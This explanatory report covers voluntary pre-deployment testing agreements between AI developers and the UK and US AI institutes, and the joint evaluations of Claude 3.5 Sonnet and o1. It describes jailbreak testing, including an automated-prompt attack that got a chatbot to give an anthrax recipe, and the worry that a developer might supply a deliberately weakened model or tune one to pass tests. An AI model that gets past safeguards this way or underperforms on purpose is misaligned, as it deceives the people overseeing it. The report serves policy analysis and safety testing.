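# Voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements and whether they prepare for mandatory AI oversight

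## How governments came to test AI models by agreement

In voluntary pre-deployment testing, an AI company lets outsiders, usually specialists in a government institute, examine a new model before its release, though no law requires the company to do so. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced institutes for this in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each signed a memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of intended cooperation that usually can't be enforced in court. The memoranda promised the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. An access agreement is a document in which a company agrees to let a government institute test its models without being legally required to. Politicians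 and researchers disagree about whether such agreements help prepare for compulsory testing or hinder it.

### What the tests are for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. The models that meet this definition change quickly. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, and by July that year British testers were working on GPT-5.6. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the skills that help a security engineer can also help someone break into networks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but neither measure is reliable.

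Testers want to know how much harm a model could help with and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes tests of both. To test the safeguards, four researchers at the British institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. To measure capability, the institute set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The testers tell the company what they find, and the company tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

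Testing a model before release can find problems before outsiders use it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still patch it afterwards, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run a copy) can't recall it.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, gives two reasons for governments to test models that companies already test themselves, and both are still sound. The companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge, so a private firm can't check its model for a weapons detail that only officials with security clearance would recognise as important.

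Governments also depend on the developers. Before release, a model exists only on machines that its developer controls, so officials can't just open an account and test it. Many of the most informative tests also need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all refusals and filters removed, because a model that declines to answer reveals little about what it knows. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) explains that the British institute disabled the companies' cyber filters for this reason when it ran cyber tests in July 2026, an option ordinary customers don't have. The company also decides how much to tell the testers, and The New York Times found that the British researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

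### From Bletchley to two institutes

The New York Times traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Formally, it succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access", and ministers designed the institute as a permanent body around that promise. The UK government hoped the companies would give the institute the same access, and said its research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems".

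The US government began with a narrow legal duty. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (30 October 2023), President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Until officials settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Covered companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their own red-teaming (structured attempts to find flaws by attacking the system). Biden relied on the Defense Production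 Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting duty did not require companies to give the government their models for testing.

That same week the Commerce Department said it would create a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, its standards agency. The timing was deliberate, and *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) notes that the announcement coincided with then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

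On 2 November 2023, the second and last day of the summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the meeting, records that participants accepted that tests should address dangers to national security, public safety and society, and should be run both before and after release. Governments would invest in their own capacity to test, share results where they could do so safely, and work towards common standards. At the summit, Sunak also launched the British institute, whose first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the models due out in 2024.

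In its summary of the summit, the UK government described this as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", but the text is looser. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which leaves open who does the evaluating, and no company promised to submit a particular model for testing by a particular date. The deal was not legally binding, and China did not sign it, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

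The statement tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries", with other governments as collaborators. This was awkward for Britain in particular, because most of the models it wanted to test were American. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms based in the United States and China still build the majority of the most advanced models, beyond British jurisdiction.

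A partnership with the Americans was the natural remedy, and Raimondo and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges and share information across their work. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the Americans under the partnership.

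Both bodies have since changed their names, partly to reflect policy. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better fitted a team working on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the team did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

The United States went further in June 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasked CAISI with reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an odd task for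 a body that might one day provide the means to regulate AI at home.

By October 2026, the US institute had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late September, President Trump had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a more important change: the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. "The UK institute" and "the US institute" are still the simplest names.

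### Testing without the power to insist

Neither institute has had the legal power to demand access to a model. The UK government said at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not take responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

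In the United States, even the duty to report is gone. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The institute and the practice of testing by agreement both outlasted the order, so a duty created by executive order can be less durable than a voluntary arrangement.

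A testing body would have a sturdier basis if an act of the legislature established it and set out its powers. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the US institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even such a law need not include a power to compel companies.

The institutes relied instead on goodwill, which governments as well as companies could withdraw. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to hold back new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

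### Rehearsal or substitute

On one view, voluntary testing prepares governments for mandatory testing. A government that passed a testing law with no tests, no trained staff and no secure way of handling an unreleased model would have little to enforce. Voluntary work develops all three, and legislators can reuse them. When a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty with penalties, the change is called hardening, and British officials seem to have expected something like it. The UK government wrote in 2023 that understanding the risks was the first step and would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI". It also listed methods for checking compliance with regulation among the tools the institute might build. The government that took office in 2024 promised to legislate, and MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* described those tests as coming "ahead of statutory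 powers".

The opposing view is that voluntary testing entrenches habits and expectations that are hard to turn into law. Companies sign terms they find acceptable. After a few years, everyone involved is used to the institute advising and the company deciding, and a law that reversed those roles would look like a breach of faith. A related worry is that the voluntary arrangement delays a law or removes the pressure for one.

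Ministers' statements show traces of this. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked for an assessment of how compulsory testing would affect public risk. The responsible minister, Narayan (2025), opened his answer in *Artificial Intelligence* with the voluntary programme and the more than 30 models it had tested. According to eWeek, he told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but also pointed out that the institute already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie disputes the claim that Britain needs no further protection because the institute provides it, arguing that the institute can't compel a company to engage with it or to act on a serious risk.

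This evidence doesn't settle whether voluntary testing prepares for mandatory oversight or delays it. Ministers plainly use existing access to models as a reason for waiting, but a minister reluctant to legislate could have found another reason, and it is hard to know what Parliament would have done if the companies had refused to cooperate in 2023. The argument for preparation relies on what officials once intended, which doesn't show that a procedure designed for willing companies will work on unwilling ones.

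Part of the difficulty is that "voluntary testing" is a bundle, and some of its contents may survive the move into law better than others. Five things could carry over:

- The access procedure is what the company hands over, in what form and how long before release. For tests of GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK institute "helpful-only" variants, which are reduced-safeguard versions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.
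- The test method is how the institute turns access into a finding. In a human uplift study, described in the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, researchers compare how far a model helps people with a harmful task against what they could manage with existing tools such as internet search.
- The legal terms settle matters such as confidentiality and who may see the results. The US and UK institutes, for example, agreed to share information only in accordance with their national laws and their "contracts", so a company's contract with one institute can limit what the other learns.
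- The consequence of a bad result is whatever has to happen when a test goes badly. For the UK institute a worrying finding serves as an early warning, and the developer still decides whether to release the model, as techUK (2024), a trade association, explained. A legislature would find little here to copy.
- Working trust is the readiness of each side to tell the other about problems early and to act on what it hears. After the US institute found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, Burges Salmon notes. Engineers may be less forthcoming once the people on the other end of the call can fine their employer.

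## What the agreements of 2024 say and how they were rewritten

Neither NIST nor the two companies appear to have published the memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The closest available substitute is NIST's announcement of 29 August, which is a few paragraphs long. Most claims about the detailed terms are therefore inferences from the announcement, later practice, or what such documents usually contain.

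### What NIST announced

According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access to "major" models before and after release, which is not necessarily a promise to hand over any particular model. NIST did not explain what makes a model "major". The agreements would also allow joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks.

NIST said the institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but it did not attribute this plan to the memoranda. The companies may have agreed to this in writing, or the institute may simply have told them to expect it.

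The companies' statements differ slightly on timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected the institute to test models "before widespread deployment", according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. Under Clark's wording, a company could offer a model to a few hundred customers before the institute tested it. The difference hardly matters in a voluntary agreement, but legislators would have to choose one of the two deadlines if they made testing mandatory.

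The announcement doesn't specify how many days of access the institute gets, whether it receives a reduced-safeguard version, who may see the results, whether the institute may publish them, or how either side can end the arrangement. Companies later supplied reduced-safeguard versions, but that doesn't prove the 2024 memoranda required them.

NIST's announcement did not describe the memoranda as non-binding, so even that is an inference, though a fairly safe one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the voluntary memoranda, which carried no penalties for violations, with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill then on its way to Governor Gavin Newsom that did. Statements of intent sometimes include a few enforceable clauses, typically on confidentiality. A company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without an enforceable promise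 of secrecy, so there is probably either such a clause in the memoranda or a separate nondisclosure agreement.

The Commerce and Energy departments signed a memorandum with each other on AI testing in the summer of 2024, and the Department of Energy (2024) published it online. It covers visits, exchanges of information, contact between evaluators, and the terms on which staff of the national laboratories may take part. Two government departments have no trade secrets to protect from competitors, so its publication shows only that the subject itself doesn't require secrecy.

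The White House has been no more forthcoming about the separate voluntary testing framework it set up in 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What British access rested on

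The UK institute was testing models before the Americans signed any agreements. Google DeepMind says it has partnered with the institute on testing since the institute began in November 2023 (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

No British access agreement from that period seems to be public either. The public basis for access was the companies' 2023 pledge to the Taskforce and the chair's statement from Bletchley. There were probably private contracts as well, since the British and American institutes had agreed to respect their existing "contracts" when sharing information, and the memoranda Britain published in 2025 refer to partnerships already under way.

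Those published memoranda are the best source of actual wording. The table sets out what each contains on testing.

| Company | Published | Wording on testing or access | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. No clause on access to models. | None stated |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Cooperation "may include expanding the existing partnership" with the institute. No clause on access to models. | None stated |
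| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | The company will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models". | 36 months |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly covers subjects other than testing, such as using AI to help citizens find government information. A sentence on continuing research through Anthropic's partnership with the institute covers testing, so the terms of access must have been set in that earlier partnership, whatever form it took.

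OpenAI's version is looser still. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks, and list what this may involve, including a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards. Because the whole list follows "may", OpenAI could decline every item without breaching the memorandum.

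Only Google DeepMind's memorandum contains an access clause. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) leaves "priority technical access" undefined and doesn't specify that access comes before release. An earlier section offers British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, where the phrase seems to mean access ahead of most other users. The institute did receive Google DeepMind's models early, but that would be hard to establish from this text.

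The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and it leaves any existing or future binding agreements unaffected. It creates no financial commitments, and neither side may process personal data for the other without a separate data-sharing agreement. The agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law that copied the access clause would therefore need to reach an American parent company.

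All three documents cover business as well as testing. The government and Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and OpenAI will help look for ways to build the data centres that ministers want. These arrangements give companies more reasons to cooperate, but they also mean that the department responsible for the testers is courting the companies whose models they test. The Google DeepMind document partly addresses this by stating that participation will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for public contracts.

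### The consortium agreement, a separate document

NIST has a public form of agreement with AI companies that is easy to confuse with the memoranda. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join a research consortium attached to the new institute. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, successful applicants would have to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for which NIST would supply a template. According to SC Magazine, OpenAI and Anthropic joined in February 2024, six months before they signed their memoranda.

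The CRADA is separate from the memoranda, so its terms are not evidence of what the memoranda say. It governs shared research in a consortium open to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST still required a CRADA in 2026, after renaming the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Government drafters also distinguish between the two types of document. Under the Energy and Commerce memorandum, staff of the national laboratories can join the consortium only "through a separate agreement".

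The CRADA is still useful for comparison, because it shows how American law already handles a company that brings valuable secrets into a federal laboratory. In a CRADA, the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities but no money, while the outside party may also contribute money. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, which authorised these agreements, fixes some terms that NIST's template has to follow and leaves the rest to negotiation.

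The statute is firmest on confidentiality. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from a company under a CRADA. For up to five years, the agency may also protect information that the joint work produces, including by refusing Freedom of Information Act requests, if that information would have counted as a trade secret had the company supplied it. If a company and the institute tested a model under a CRADA, this protection could cover the test results as well as the model.

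A company keeps the inventions its employees make, and in return normally gives the government a free and irrevocable licence to use them for research and other government purposes. When laboratory staff make or share in an invention, the company can have an option on an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. In a consortium, the members share those options. Congress had commercial products in mind when it set these terms, but in AI testing the most valuable invention might be the test itself. The institute would not want one developer to hold exclusive rights over a method it needs to use on all of them.

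The statute has no general rule on liability, so the parties have to write their own. Federal agencies usually give no warranty for what they contribute and accept responsibility for their employees' mistakes only as far as federal law on claims against the government allows. An AI developer's main risk is a leak of its model's weights from a government computer. Such a leak could cost far more than an ordinary laboratory accident, and a standard clause written for damaged equipment would offer little protection.

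Publication is also largely up to the parties. The law lets an agency withhold sensitive results but doesn't require anyone to publish the rest. Research agreements of this kind commonly give each side time to review the other's draft and ask for confidential material to be removed before publication. This review suits a scientific paper, but a warning about a dangerous model may be too urgent to wait for it.

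The parties also set their own terms for termination, and CRADAs commonly let either side leave after giving written notice. The duty of confidentiality then continues, and the government keeps any irrevocable licence it has already received. But the company no longer has to contribute anything new, including access to its next model, which is what matters to a testing body.

### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

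On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government does not appear to have published the original or updated texts, so outsiders cannot compare them.

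NIST's 2024 announcement described research on "capabilities and safety risks" across a range of areas. Its 2026 announcement emphasised national security and listed among the aims giving government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The second announcement also doesn't mention the UK institute, which the first presented as a close partner. This could mean that a clause on sharing feedback with the UK institute was dropped from the agreements, or only that the press office chose to emphasise other things.

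The 2026 announcement gives more detail about procedure. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government could take part and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the institute convenes from several agencies. Improvements to the companies' products remained voluntary.

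The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where cleared officials can compare a model's answers with secret government information. If the finding is classified too, a company whose engineers have no clearance may learn that its model has a problem but not enough to fix it. The announcement doesn't explain how the agreements deal with this.

Within a week the announcement was gone. By 11 May its address showed the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later redirected to the institute's main site. A source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) said the institute's staff were told to remove the announcement without explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record about why the page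 was gone or whether the programme was continuing. An industry source described a struggle over whether advanced testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the national security agencies.

Deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, but outsiders had no other text to consult. Soon they also had fewer test results. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the memoranda give anyone a right to see published results, nobody seems to have enforced it.

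The same flexibility had made the expansion possible. NIST stressed that it had drafted the agreements to allow a quick response to advances in AI. The administration changed the purpose of the partnerships, added classified work and brought in three more developers without asking Congress for anything. A federal regulation would normally have required public notice and a comment period. That process would have been slower, but it would have produced a public text.

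### Which terms a legislature could copy

Access before and after release is the easiest term to turn into law. A legislature can require certain developers to submit certain models, as long as it defines what the memoranda seem to have left to the parties' judgment: which models are covered, what counts as release, and how long the testers get. It can also specify the form of access. Requiring a version with reduced safeguards would be harder to enforce, because the developer has to make it. A reluctant company could supply a copy that performs badly, and the testers would struggle to prove that this was deliberate.

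Confidentiality terms would transfer well to a testing law, which might protect companies better than they are protected now. The CRADA statute offers a model, but its specific protection covers only information from parties to a CRADA, so a testing law would need its own version. The legislature could also set liability rules, including who pays for a leak, without waiting for each company to negotiate. The CRADA's patent terms would be less useful, because they reward a partner for joining a research project, and a regulator has no obvious reason to demand a licence to a company's inventions as part of a safety test.

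The known terms of the memoranda contain no publication rule. A statute could require the institute to publish a summary of each test, with an exception for dangerous details and trade secrets. After the events of 2026, this may be the addition that would make the most difference, since it would bind the government as well as the companies.

Classified testing would transfer only partly to mandatory oversight. A law could easily require a company to let cleared officials test its model on a secure network. A company can accept a finding it isn't allowed to read as long as it remains free to release the model anyway. If the finding could block a release, the company would want to challenge it, and the legislature would have to create a way for a court or a cleared representative to examine the evidence.

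The research terms depend most on the right to withdraw. Isaac and Larter describe Google DeepMind sharing "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the British institute and holding technical discussions with its team. A statute can compel a company to deliver a model and answer listed questions, but it can do little to make engineers volunteer ideas or raise concerns that nobody has asked about. Similarly, the OpenAI memorandum's list of things the parties "may" do would, as a legal duty, be either meaningless or much more demanding than what OpenAI accepted.

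A testing law also couldn't keep the agreements' expiry and exit terms in their present form. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs for 36 months, after which the company can decline to renew it, but a company subject to a testing law could avoid testing only by keeping its model off the market. The right to exit also restrains the testers, because an institute that leaks secrets or makes pointless requests risks losing access to the next model. A law would have to restrain them instead by limiting the institute's powers and giving companies a right of appeal, neither of which a voluntary agreement needs.

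## The first joint tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

On 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after NIST announced the memoranda, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, which the American and British institutes had already tested together. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they then jointly tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long obsolete, but the two technical reports are still useful because they describe step by step what the testers did with their access, which NIST's announcement had left almost entirely unspecified.

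### The British test of June 2024

The UK institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own in June. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, mentions the test but gives no results. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called sharing the model a rare move and reported that, until then, the institute had apparently received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

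British officials and the companies had struggled to agree on the form of access. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials first asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request. But if the institute tested a model on the company's own computers, employees could watch and perhaps adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. The institute had to trust the companies about the logs, because an outside tester can't easily check that none are kept.

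A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the institute probably had only the shallowest access in June. Its reasons were that Anthropic would have advertised deeper access, and that Anthropic's model card described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. This is an argument from silence, so it's weak evidence about what happened. But the underlying worry is sound, because a tester with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability that users, who have much more time, later find.

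### One test from start to finish

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how the institute did much of the work on a test before it had the model. It designed, reviewed and approved its experiments in advance, and even drafted the report. The institute called this preregistration, a scientific term for committing to a method before seeing the data. It left only the final prompts and settings until it had the model. The institute also gave each company and each exercise a code name, and limited information to named groups of staff.

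For the October test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) chose four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared their methods and interpretations of the findings. They had the model for "a limited period" and did not publish the number of days. Given the date of the memoranda, the US institute can't have had it for much more than eight weeks, and probably had it for far less.

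Once they had access, the testers went through four steps:

1. They ran early versions of the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the testing software to remove those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

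The practice tasks matter because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In the cyber tests, the model sometimes found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. British staff identified those cases by hand and counted them as successes. Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks also guards against overstating the model's ability, which can happen when testers tune their prompts to the questions they will later score.

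For many of the tasks, the institutes ran the model as an agent, using software that let it act on a computer rather than only answer questions. The software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action. The software then carried out the action in an isolated virtual machine and added the result to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished or reached its step limit.

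The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the US institute also compared it with o1-preview in some tests. For human comparisons they used existing data, such as the scores of PhD-level biologists on a published benchmark and the times of teams in hacking competitions.

The US institute also had a version of the model with reduced safeguards, apparently supplied by Anthropic. The only use the institutes described was automatic grading in the safeguard tests, because an ordinary model might have refused to read the harmful material. They gave no indication that they ran the biology or cyber tests on it.

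The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Anthropic acknowledged the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The full report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release, with a summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Neither the report nor the summary describes how Anthropic replied or whether it changed anything.

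### What the tests measured

The table gives the main scores for the upgraded Sonnet and o1. In the cyber rows, a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker who can tell that a break-in failed can try again. The figure after ± is one standard error, an estimate of how much the score might have differed with other tasks. Where the table has no such figure, the institutes mostly showed uncertainty as error bars on charts.

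| Test | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber, US institute | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cyber, UK institute, non-expert level | 29 in the Sonnet test | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, UK institute, apprentice level | 14, then 13 | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| AI development, US institute | 9, then 8 | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
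| Software engineering, UK institute | Part of 14 task families | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning, UK institute | Part of 14 task families | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning, UK institute | Part of 14 task families | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tasks, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. The US institute took 40 of these tasks from professional-level competitions. On these, the upgraded Sonnet did about as well as models already on the market, and any difference was smaller than the measurement error. None of the models in either joint test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

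The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones whose answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. Most were at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security training, or an "apprentice", who has one to three years in the field. None required the skill of a state-backed hacking team.

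British testers also gave the upgraded Sonnet hints on challenges it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. In one, it reliably found two of three weaknesses but could not carry out the central, cryptographic part even with hints. A government can learn more from this method than from an automatic score about a realistic attacker, who would work alongside the model. But the method is slow, and the testers tried it on only three tasks.

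To test AI development skills, the US institute asked models to improve the quality or speed of small machine-learning systems. A score of zero meant no improvement on a simple baseline, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant. The UK institute used tasks that would take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. Models did reasonably well on the short tasks but failed nearly all the long machine-learning tasks.

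The table omits biology because the US institute presented its main biology results as charts. It tested the model on 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. With software tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It was about level with them at reading tables and clearly worse at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish those findings.

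The biology results are too limited to justify alarm. The questions covered ordinary research rather than knowledge of weapons, and the US institute itself wanted laboratory studies with human volunteers before drawing conclusions about real-world harm. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a response from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, nevertheless treated both the biology and safeguard results as alarming.

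The safeguard results were worse. The US institute used publicly known techniques to get the upgraded Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both noted that other public models had the same weakness. Withholding Sonnet would therefore have protected few people, which makes Anthropic's decision to release it easier to defend.

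### How o1's faults affected its test

The December test of o1 followed the same plan but left out safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered cyber, biology and AI development. The version they received did not yet have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so a safeguard test would have been of limited use.

That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added ways for the software to recover from errors, then ran all the tests twice because some faults remained after the first run. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

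One British result suggests how much testing an unfinished version could matter. In a set of tasks called Bugged Tools, a model has to notice when a tool is giving wrong output. The early version of o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 73% of the time. It is hard to believe that the newer model was really that much worse at noticing errors. Its low score may well reflect the unfinished state of the software more than how the released model would perform for users.

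Even so, o1 did well in the American cyber test, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. All the models faced the same 40 challenges, so this is stronger evidence of progress than the overlapping standard errors in the table suggest.

In biology, o1's results depended on how the US institute asked the questions. On the 33 cloning questions, o1 scored below human experts when it answered once, but matched them when the institute took its most frequent answer out of 20. When staff rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of picking one, scores generally fell for o1 and the comparison models, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had overstated their abilities. The institute said it remained uncertain what o1's biological abilities meant for real-world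 risks.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of what o1 and the other models had done in the cyber tests. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and on each model's strengths, but the institutes did not publish those opinions.

OpenAI did not publish the institutes' results with the model either. The *o1 System Card* (2024), dated the day of the release, states that the two institutes had tested "a version of" o1 and that their evaluations were not included in the report. Anyone deciding that day whether to use the model had to rely on findings from OpenAI and the outside testers it had chosen.

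### What the institutes thought was missing

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tried only simple agent software and had spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. Users with more time and money would probably get better results from the models. The UK institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

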